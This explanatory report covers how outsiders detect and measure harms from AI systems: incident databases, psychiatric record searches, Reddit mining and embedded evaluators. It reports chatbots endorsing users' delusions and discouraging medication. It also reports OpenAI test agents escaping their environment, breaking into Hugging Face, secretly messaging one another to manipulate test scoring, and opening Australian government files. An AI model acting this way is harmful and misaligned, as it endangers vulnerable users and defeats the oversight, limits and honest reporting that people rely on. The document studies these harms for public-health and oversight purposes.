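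Routing services offer a view across developers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from requests sent through the routing service OpenRouter. The data included the model, time and number of tokens for each request but none of the text. OpenRouter's software sorted about 0.25% of the prompts by topic, all from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount. Roleplay was unexpectedly popular, which matters because long, personal conversations with invented characters are a plausible source of harm.

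Employees of OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote the study, which describes the platform's data as representative. That is doubtful, because customers who go to a routing service to choose among hundreds of models are unlikely to resemble people who open ChatGPT on their phones. OpenRouter also handles a small share of all use. In May 2026 Google's models were processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*, so OpenRouter's 100 trillion is about what Google processes in a day. Control of the data may soon change, since the payments company Stripe reportedly agreed in August 2026 to buy OpenRouter, according to Contrary Research.

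| Source | Who used which system, and how much | What happened to them | Includes non-users | Who controls the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' logs | Yes, for the developer's own products | Only if the developer asks | No | The developer |
| Surveys | What people remember and admit | What people remember and admit | Yes | Whoever runs the survey |
| Browsing panels | Visits to a site, rarely the conversation | Only their other browsing | Yes | The panel company |
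| Donated histories | Yes, for the systems people donate from | Only if researchers ask | No | The researchers |
| Routing statistics | The model and the amount, but not the person | No | No | The routing service |

### Why exposure is harder to define than for a pill

Analysts can measure the use of a drug in doses, but for AI they could count users, conversations, messages or tokens, and these measures can disagree widely. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that token totals mostly reflect computing effort. In Anthropic's data on work-related use, a conversation about building an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median. Counting tokens would therefore give someone building an app at least 15 times the exposure of someone asking for an explanation, even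 if the explanation was about whether two drugs are safe together.

One model can also serve many products. A model that behaves well in its developer's own chatbot may behave badly in a companion app whose deployer has told it to agree with everything. An analyst therefore needs to count use by both model and product to catch harms specific to one product as well as faults shared by several.

Developers change the model behind a product without changing the product's name, and users may not notice. Suppose a faulty version makes some harm ten times as likely, and the developer replaces it after a month. A study that records only whether people used the product that year will find a relative risk of (10 + 11) ÷ 12, or 1.75, because the other eleven months were normal. The same misclassification weakens a drug study when its records list the wrong people as users. A donated history would help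 because it includes the model's name, but a label such as "GPT-5" may not show which update a person was using.

Some people also use more than one system. In the December 2025 survey, about 72% of those who had asked a chatbot about health had used ChatGPT and 47% had used Google's Gemini, so at least 19% had used both. Each developer's logs would show only part of these people's exposure.

Finally, there may soon be few non-users left to compare with users. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots had about 243 million weekly users in the United States in December 2025, or seven for every ten Americans, although the estimate probably counts people twice if they use two systems. The remaining non-users are likely to be older or poorer, or to differ in other ways that affect their health. Researchers could compare heavy users with light users instead, but loneliness or depression may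 lead people to use chatbots more. It might be fairer to compare people who used a system just before an update with those who used it just after, if researchers know the date of the update.

Some victims have never used the AI system that harmed them. When a criminal uses a cloned voice to ask a grandmother for money, the people at risk are those who receive such calls, and no usage logs list them.

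### What the incident databases collect and miss

To count harms from AI, outsiders rely heavily on databases of reported incidents. The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects alleged harms and near misses that involve an AI system. Volunteers submit news articles, legal filings and social media posts, and human editors group them into incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues counted, the database had 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the submissions, so its contents depend a good deal on what those people read.

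The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, is more automated. A language model classifies groups of articles from a news service as describing an incident, a hazard (something that could have caused harm) or neither. By the same count, it had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The software processes articles in four-day windows, so a death that returns to the news when the family sues may appear twice.

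Both databases overrepresent sudden, dramatic harms to English speakers who complain publicly. They are likely to miss a credit-scoring system that quietly penalizes some neighborhoods. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize that AI played a part, and make a record of it, and that record has to reach a person willing to report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and its definitions have to cover the case. If each of these six filters let through half the cases that reached it, one in 64 would enter the database.

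The entries also lack the detail needed to find a cause. They don't contain activity logs or details of the system and the tools it used, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). Even the company involved can be unclear. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which combined three databases into 1,901 incidents, used the news articles rather than the databases' labels to identify each system's provider and deployer, partly because the AIID had listed hackers who exploited one of Meta's AI systems as its deployers, alongside Meta.

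Counts from these databases may rise because systems become more dangerous, more people use them, or journalists take more interest. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses Google search trends to estimate the effect of public attention, and records of miles driven to calculate rates for driverless cars. Few other AI systems have as good a measure of use as miles driven. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that even for cars, it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show a difference in rare, severe crashes.

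*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compared an incident index with a usage index and found that use was rising much faster. The report has only three years of data, and its incident index doesn't separate near misses from harms. The result might mean that AI is becoming safer per use, or that reporters now ignore failures that would have been news in 2023.

### Estimating harm from public data

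Mengesha and colleagues propose a more careful way to make such comparisons. The analyst begins with a four-part question, called SORT: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. The question takes the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?"

The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure in two periods. The framework ranks the evidence in four tiers:

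1. An authoritative source gives the figure directly, as crash filings do.
2. The analyst combines partial sources, such as a survey and a census.
3. Experts suggest a plausible range.
4. The analyst declines to give an estimate, because the experts disagree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

In the framework, a trend is "mitigating" if exposure grows while harm per exposure falls, and "escalating" if both grow. It is "concentrating" if exposure shrinks while harm per exposure grows, and "receding" if both shrink. If the estimates are too uncertain to tell, the trend is "unclassifiable".

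In their main example, they wanted to know how often, in 2024 and in 2025, a chatbot encouraged thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in conversations where Americans sought its support. They first searched the AIID for a minimum number. It had two matching incidents in 2024, both individual suicides, and twelve in 2025. A language model estimated that those twelve involved between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm.

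Nearly all of the increase came from two of the twelve entries. One described an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other described an assessment of chatbot characters designed to promote various harms. Neither entry is a count of what the question is about. A user who mentions suicide may get a good answer, and a harmful character may have had no conversations with Americans. The range therefore isn't a minimum. The other ten entries were six individual cases, three safety tests and a warning from a psychologists' association. In the AIM, after removing duplicates and general articles, Mengesha and colleagues found one case in 2024 and three in 2025, which they counted as four harms.

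Such small counts can't show how often chatbots respond badly, so they turned to the second tier. In October 2025 OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". At the 850 million weekly users ChatGPT had by December, that would be nearly 1.3 million people a week. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone worse, because people in distress may turn to it for help. It also depends on OpenAI's own method of detecting distress, and the company acknowledges that small changes in measuring something so rare can greatly change the result.

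Mengesha and colleagues applied the 0.15% to all chatbot users in the United States. In January 2024 there were about 34 million a week, which gives 51,000 relevant conversations a week. They then needed the share of bad answers. OpenAI had published how often its models gave what it considered an undesired response in difficult conversations about suicide, and from this they estimated 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. Adding up the months gives these totals:

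| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% |

Mengesha and colleagues label the trend "mitigating" because exposure tripled and harm per exposure fell by almost half, even though the estimated number of bad responses rose by 1.6 million. They have only medium confidence in this label, which had a weight of 58.6% in their simulation of the uncertainty.

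The totals are probably too high, because OpenAI measured undesired responses in conversations it described as challenging, and chatbots presumably do better in ordinary ones. Mengesha and colleagues also had to read some percentages from graphs and had no figures for models older than GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

The trend has a deeper weakness, because the harm estimate is exposure multiplied by the share of bad responses, and dividing it by exposure returns that share. The number of users and the 0.15% affect the result only by changing how much weight each month gets. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation is therefore OpenAI's assessment of its own models, extended to other companies' models. If those other models handled a third of the conversations in 2025 and hadn't improved at all, the overall share of bad responses would have fallen only to about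 42%, making the improvement a third smaller.

This also leaves out the users who may be most at risk. Many of the best-known suicide cases involve teenagers, and Character.AI, an app popular with teenagers, had 45 million monthly users in 2025. A single national average could fall while the rate for teenagers on companion apps rose. Google, whose Gemini is the second most popular system, had not published a figure comparable to OpenAI's as of May 2026.

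The framework does worse when people deliberately use AI to cause harm. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose what they use and failed attacks often go unreported. They could classify the trend in voice-clone fraud only by using a broad population as the denominator, rather than the people criminals had called.

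## Who outside the developers has detected AI harms?

Outsiders can't yet calculate how often AI systems harm people, but they have detected several specific harms. Relatives, doctors and reporters drew attention to chatbot users with delusions. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, reported a break-in before OpenAI traced it to its own AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. But another intrusion, into an Australian government portal, came to light only because OpenAI noticed it.

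### Patients with delusions

In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. Users, and especially their relatives, have since sent him accounts that support the idea, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. News reports of similar cases followed, and he called on doctors to publish cases of their own. Outsiders raised the concern publicly, but nobody outside the companies knows what developers had already seen in their logs.

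Many psychiatrists now use the term "AI-associated psychosis." *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) adopts the term because it describes an association without implying that chatbots are the cause.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a British man in his thirties who had taken psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total, and he came to believe that his brain had been perfected. He later gave the doctors a transcript of his conversation with ChatGPT. One reply read, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." Others discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed, although the chatbot also advised him to sleep and not to quit his job without a plan. Shah and Morrin think the substances he had taken were the more likely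 cause, and that any contribution from the chatbot is speculative.

In a Canadian case, the chatbot's effect on treatment is clearer than its effect on the illness. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas treated a 19-year-old who had barely improved after six weeks on an antipsychotic (*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, 2026). A peer-support worker who had won his trust learned that he spent hours a day talking to a chatbot he called Noah. It had agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. The doctors switched him to long-acting injections and helped him cut back on the chatbot, and he improved over about three months. Without the support worker, the doctors might have concluded that the drug didn't work.

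Doctors often don't hear about their patients' chatbot use. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) cites a November 2025 survey in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of these, 63.3% had told nobody. Psychiatrists don't routinely ask new patients about chatbots, just as Lenz at first did not ask the mothers in Hamburg about drugs.

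Even if they asked, a few patients would prove little, because psychosis has many other causes and chatbots, like the MMR vaccine, are so common that many patients would have used them anyway. Kahlon and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 49% of Americans used chatbots.

PBS's *Using an AI chatbot for therapy or health advice?* (2025) reported that a 60-year-old man poisoned himself and became psychotic after ChatGPT suggested replacing the salt in his diet with sodium bromide. Shah and Morrin say only that a chatbot "reportedly" made the suggestion. Bromide poisoning is now very rare and a blood test can confirm it, so anyone who diagnoses it will ask where the bromide came from, which leads to the chatbot.

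The medical literature is smaller than it looks. Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, say they analyzed 35 reported instances, but these are publications, including opinion articles, a survey of 1,004 Chinese students and a review of press coverage, as well as reports on individual patients.

### Searching psychiatric records

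Østergaard's group then looked for cases among patients not selected for chatbot use. They searched the notes of 53,974 people who had contact with psychiatric services in one Danish region between September 2022 and June 2025. Two researchers read the 181 notes that contained "chatbot", "ChatGPT" or one of 20 likely misspellings, and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. The main problem was delusions in 11, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots in helpful ways, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

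*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 7 October 2026) describes a larger search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The search counted only patients diagnosed with psychosis.

| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Patients in psychiatric or behavioral care | 53,974 | 215,712 |
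| Patients whose notes suggest that a chatbot worsened delusions or psychosis | 11 | 28 |
| Rate per 100,000 patients | 20 | 13 |

Neither rate shows how common the problem is, because both depend on what clinicians happened to write down. The Danish notes mentioned chatbots for only 126 patients. If one patient in ten had used a chatbot, the notes would have recorded about 2% of the users. Østergaard called the cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. He also said part of the rise in such notes was probably due to staff becoming more aware of chatbots.

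Bergson and colleagues found that 17 of their 28 patients (61%) were in a first episode of psychosis, compared with 3 of 17 patients whose notes mentioned harmless chatbot use. They suggest that people early in the illness may be especially vulnerable. Doctors may also be more likely to ask about recent habits during a first episode. The chatbot seemed to have worsened existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and to have set off psychosis in a previously healthy person in only three.

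The notes on 24 of the 28 patients date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. But that period makes up 57% of the months searched, and chatbot use was growing throughout, so most cases would probably fall in it even if GPT-4o were no worse than earlier models.

Bergson and colleagues say their rate, 0.013% of patients, converges with OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But a share of patients over three years isn't comparable with a share of one week's users, let alone of messages. OpenAI's estimate also doesn't show harm. The 0.07% amounts to about 560,000 people a week, but roughly one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so more than 2.5 million ChatGPT users would have the illness anyway if they were typical of the population.

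Both research groups stress that they can't show causation, because nobody knows how these patients would have fared without a chatbot. Researchers at two California universities plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

### Reports to a support group

Some people harmed by chatbots never see a psychiatrist. From August 2025 to February 2026 the Human Line Project, a Montreal support group, collected accounts of harm through a form on its website. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 185 of them in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, 95 from the affected people and 90 from relatives, partners and others. They judged that 102 described delusions, and that in 50 of these the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. Four accounts, all second-hand,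 described a suicide.

The form may have shaped some of the results. The most common theme among the delusions, found in 47 of the 102 accounts, was that the AI was conscious, but the form for relatives asked directly whether the person had said so. In the 86 accounts that gave a date, the harms cluster between April and September 2025, soon after OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering. Morrin and colleagues mention this timing but add that growing use could explain the cluster. The form's opening in August 2025 could also explain it, since people were likely to describe something recent.

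The raters agreed on whether delusions were present in 71% of accounts, and much of that agreement could have arisen by chance. Morrin and colleagues describe the results as "preliminary signal detection", not as evidence of prevalence or cause. Two of them have received OpenAI funding for other research, and the support group's chief executive is also an author.

### Reporters and bereaved families

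Newspapers were ahead of medical journals in reporting this phenomenon. As late as June 2026, Shah and Morrin wrote that the reports had come mainly from the news media. Abesadze and colleagues cite a review that found 36 cases in press coverage. Severe outcomes were disproportionately common among adolescents, though this may reflect what editors choose to publish as much as who is at risk.

For an investigation published in January 2026, the New York Times heard from more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*. A psychologist at Vanderbilt had seen seven patients in a year whose delusions grew worse after long conversations with AI. A forensic psychiatrist in California said chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of the roughly 30 people she evaluated in violent felony cases the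 year before. The reporters gathered cases from many clinics, as the Mayo Clinic doctors once did by phone for fen-phen. However, clinicians who had seen no such patients had less reason to answer, so the responses can't be used to estimate how common these cases are.

Families have found cases that no doctor could have reported. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to its companion chatbot before he killed himself. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death after finding months of ChatGPT conversations about suicide on his phone. Their complaint quotes ChatGPT's replies and alleges that OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

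If that allegation is true, the company's software detected the danger before his parents did, but nobody acted on it. The suit made the conversations public, much as suits against Firestone uncovered complaints about its tires. This was possible because the parents could open their son's phone. Other families may be locked out or may not think to look.

### Mining Reddit for complaints

Social media posts can reveal problems that are too minor or too strange to bring to a doctor or a court. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, dating from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model picked out 575,000 that described harms from AI or worries about them and sorted these into 12 categories. The largest was user frustration (45% of posts), followed by errors and fabrications (16%) and psychological distress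 (14%).

To check the filter, two researchers reviewed 50 posts it had selected and 50 it had rejected. The published accuracy figures imply that 35 of the selected posts and one of the rejected posts were about AI harms. If those rates held for all the posts, the filter selected about 400,000 relevant posts and missed about 100,000 among the 5.1 million it rejected, so it caught about 80% of them. The rate within the sample was 97%, but the sample underrepresented rejected posts, which outnumbered selected ones by about nine to one. The 80% estimate could easily be far off because it depends on a single misjudged post. About 170,000 of the selected posts probably don't describe an AI harm.

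Some 8,500 posts expressed grief over the loss of an AI companion, a harm missing from the expert lists that Rowe and colleagues consulted. These posts surged in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. Rowe and colleagues say the effect was visible within days.

The researchers analyzed the posts afterwards, though, knowing the dates of the product changes, so they had the same advantage of hindsight as those who re-examined the Vioxx records. OpenAI also hardly needed the warning, since it brought GPT-4o back after users protested. A better test would be whether the method can detect a harm that nobody has announced. The rise in complaints about AI agents in early 2026 comes closer to such a test. One user returned to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory.

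Most of the researchers work for Google, which makes one of the leading chatbots, and they used a Google model to classify the posts. By the usual test of independence, the study doesn't qualify as a source on harms from Google's own products. The researchers plan to publish the labeled data with paraphrased summaries instead of the original posts, so outsiders can check the categories but not easily the original wording. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. More than 70% of the posts described harm to the person writing, so harms to others appear less often.

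### Agents that entered other organizations' systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could find and exploit software flaws. Agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's security team noticed a flood of simultaneous attempts, some clumsy, that did not look like a human attacker's work, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's August technical report says OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

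Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents had opened five customer data sets, apparently to look for the answers to their test. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) summarizes a separate investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were cooperating to manipulate how the test was scored. It cautioned that the records were incomplete and so large that it had used other AI agents to help read them.

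Hugging Face could therefore detect the attack from its own records, but explaining how the agents had organized themselves required records of their messages to one another. Its staff tried to study the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety restrictions blocked the work, so they had to switch to an open model that they could run themselves. Security investigators later found that OpenAI's agents had been probing the platform for weeks before the main attack, according to The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026).

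No outsider appears to have noticed the Australian intrusion. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting public health data accessed three Australian government websites and opened private files of general statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI says that the agent reached no patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites government documents showing that OpenAI noted the intrusion on 12 August and e-mailed the government on 10 September, and that nobody read the message until the next day. The e-mail went to a general public inbox. Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week earlier, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, but the government had not yet received formal notice.

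Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said staff had treated the matter as a technical problem and looked for technical counterparts to tell. OpenAI had since reported another intrusion to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*. At the same hearing, an Anthropic executive said the company had searched hundreds of millions of interaction records for similar intrusions into Australian government sites and found none. Outsiders cannot repeat that search.

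Companies could decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including reporting deadlines.

The number of undisclosed incidents may be large. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the complaint, the company told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and it had made 27 of these incidents public. Some of the incidents may have harmed nobody, and no court has tested the allegations. If the complaint is right, about two-thirds of the incidents were unknown to the public until a state used its legal power to demand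 answers. NHTSA had similar power to demand Firestone's claims data but did not use it in time.

### Harms that would escape notice

Hugging Face caught the intruders because it had a security team and because hundreds of agents attacked at once. The victim may not notice a single agent reading files on a poorly monitored system, as in Australia.

Among chatbot users, the harms most likely to escape notice are ordinary ones. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people, which can occur even when no single reply is unsafe. Kahlon and colleagues cite a survey of 20,847 American adults in which frequent AI use was associated with a 30% higher risk of at least moderate depression. The survey can't show which came first. Even if chatbots caused the whole increase, they would account for only about 23% of the depression among frequent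 users. As with heart attacks among Vioxx patients, doctors would see nothing unusual, and few patients would think to report their depression as a possible chatbot harm.

Bad advice can also go unnoticed if the user never learns it was wrong. Someone who follows a chatbot's suggestion to stop a blood-pressure drug and has a stroke a year later may not connect the two, and the hospital may not either. The developer would have the conversation but no record of the stroke.

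## Which independent data sources could be built for AI?

Outsiders who study harm from AI will usually have to combine records from different owners, one of whom may be the company whose product they are checking. Vioxx was easier to study because one health plan had records of both prescriptions and heart attacks.

The table applies the five tests to seven possible sources, assuming that somebody builds each one well. Several already exist in a limited form.

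| Source | Exposure | Outcome | Comparison group | Can the developer block it? | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside queries on developers' logs | Yes, for one developer's products | Only what users say in conversations | Light users, or users before an update | Yes, unless a law or contract prevents it | Regulators, developers |
| Embedded evaluators | The company's own use of its models | How the models behave | Earlier models | Partly, through access and redactions | Developers, regulators |
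| Donated histories linked to health records | Yes | Yes | Light users | Hardly, while users can export their data | Regulators, doctors |
| A question in medical records | What patients remember | Yes | Yes | No | Doctors, regulators |
| Deployers' logs | Yes | Often | Staff or sites without the system | Sometimes, by contract | Deployers |
| Insurers' claims | Only if insurers record the model | Losses that somebody claims | Similar firms that don't use AI | No | Insurers, through prices and conditions |
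| Public reporting portals | Only for people who report | What they report | No | No, if an outsider runs the portal | Whoever runs the portal |

An eighth proposal, identifiers for models and agents, would hold no data itself but would make the other sources more precise.

### Outside queries on developers' logs

Sentinel lets the FDA query records that insurers keep. A regulator or a university group could do the same with AI developers by writing a program to count, for example, how many users had long conversations about suicide each week. The developer would run the program on its own computers, and only the totals would leave the company.

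Developers already do something similar for themselves. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes Clio, an Anthropic system that groups similar Claude conversations and has Claude label the groups. Anthropic also searched its own records for intrusions into Australian government sites. But outsiders can't choose what developers look for or check what they find.

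The main difference from Sentinel is that the developer, not insurers, would hold the records. Insurers don't make the drugs, so they gain little by hiding a side effect, while a developer could gain a great deal by hiding a harm. Independence would therefore have to come from control over the queries, audits to check that the records are complete, and the right to publish.

If outsiders control the queries, they write the definitions as well as the questions. To check OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, for example, they would need to run their own detector on the same conversations. They could also publish each question before the developer runs it, so people would notice if no answer appeared.

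Outsiders can check whether the logs are complete by searching them for conversations they know took place, drawn from donated user histories or their own test accounts. If the logs leave out 1% of conversations at random, a search for 300 known conversations has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But the gaps may not be random. Anthropic's published studies leave out customers who reach Claude through cloud platforms, so an auditor would need test conversations on every route to the model.

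### Embedded evaluators and the right to publish

Developers and outsiders are already negotiating the right to publish for embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers working inside a developer with some of the access its staff have. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let these evaluators control what they publish. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters report, cites people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. OpenAI replied that it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions.

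On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face break-in (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing what they cover. Newer partners get less. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

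OpenAI's arrangements are shorter and narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as partners. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

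Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, who said that only two of the four partners seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

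In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo did win the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least tell whether it found nothing or could not look.

Evaluators who depend on a developer for money may also be less candid. Anthropic pays its evaluator Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

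The argument for embedding evaluators in AI companies is that problems can arise before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells this kind of work, but the argument is sound, since the agents escaped during an internal test. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that in the outside investigation that followed, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public.

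Embedded evaluators offer much less information about harm to the public. Anthropic has put customer data off limits to METR. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's partners are examining whether its models do what the company intends and whether its safeguards would detect it if they didn't. An evaluator could read everything these agreements allow and still not know whether heavy users of Claude or ChatGPT become depressed.

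### Donated histories linked to health records

Users can export their own chat histories and give them to researchers without going through the developer. Researchers already collect these histories, and donors could also agree to have them linked to their medical records. Linkage would be easiest in a country like Denmark, where a donor would only have to add an identity number. The developer would have little power to stop such a study in Europe, where the law entitles people to a copy of their data.

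The difficulty is the number of donors. Suppose an illness strikes 1 in 10,000 light users a year, and researchers want to know whether heavy use doubles the risk. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here *p₁* is the risk among light users (0.0001) and *p₂* the risk among heavy users (0.0002). The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power). The formula gives about 235,000 people per group, followed for a year. Even a study that large would have only roughly 24 cases among the light users and 47 among the heavy users.

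| Yearly risk among light users | Yearly risk among heavy users | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 2,300 |
| 10 in 100 | 13 in 100 | 1,800 |

In the earlier donation study, only about 15% of participants gave a history that researchers could link to other records. At that rate, researchers would have to ask about 1.6 million people to fill each group in the top row. A university could afford to study the last row, a 30% increase in a common condition such as depression.

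Studies of rare illnesses need far fewer data donors if they start with the patients, as Herbst did with vaginal cancer. If 10% of healthy people are heavy users and heavy use doubles the odds of the illness, about 280 patients and 280 controls would give the same power. Finding the patients would still take a year of records from some 2.5 million people, but only the patients and controls would need to donate data.

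This design is more vulnerable to bias because patients who blame a chatbot may be more willing to donate their conversations. If heavy users who fall ill are twice as willing to donate as light users who fall ill, and the controls show no such difference, a harmless chatbot will have an odds ratio of 2, which is the effect the researchers were looking for.

### A question in medical records

Doctors could avoid that bias by asking about chatbot use at routine visits, before patients fall ill, and recording the answer in a fixed field like the one for smoking. The Danish and Tennessee psychiatric studies had to rely on what clinicians happened to write in their notes. Any hospital could add the question without a developer's permission.

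A yes-or-no question would be nearly useless, because about half of Americans already use chatbots. The field should record the product, the hours of use per week and whether the person uses it for health or emotional support. If a tenth of a health plan's members were heavy users, the plan would need answers from about 1.7 million members to detect a doubling of the 1-in-10,000 illness within a year. Several American plans have that many members. Some patients will answer wrongly, but because they answer before anyone falls ill, their errors would tend to mask a real harm rather than produce a false signal of one.

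Asking the question would also take clinicians about 42,000 hours over 10 million visits, at 15 seconds each. A form in the waiting room would take less of their time, and psychiatric clinics, where the suspicion is strongest, could start first.

### Deployers' logs

A deployer sometimes has records of both what an AI system produced and what happened afterward. A hospital that uses an AI scribe, which drafts notes from a recorded consultation, has the draft, the doctor's corrections and the patient's later records. Dai and colleagues suggest that staff reports and the scribe's editing history could reveal, for example, that the scribe tends to make mistakes about medicines that patients must take on a schedule. If the hospital introduced the scribe in one department at a time, the departments still without it would serve as a comparison group.

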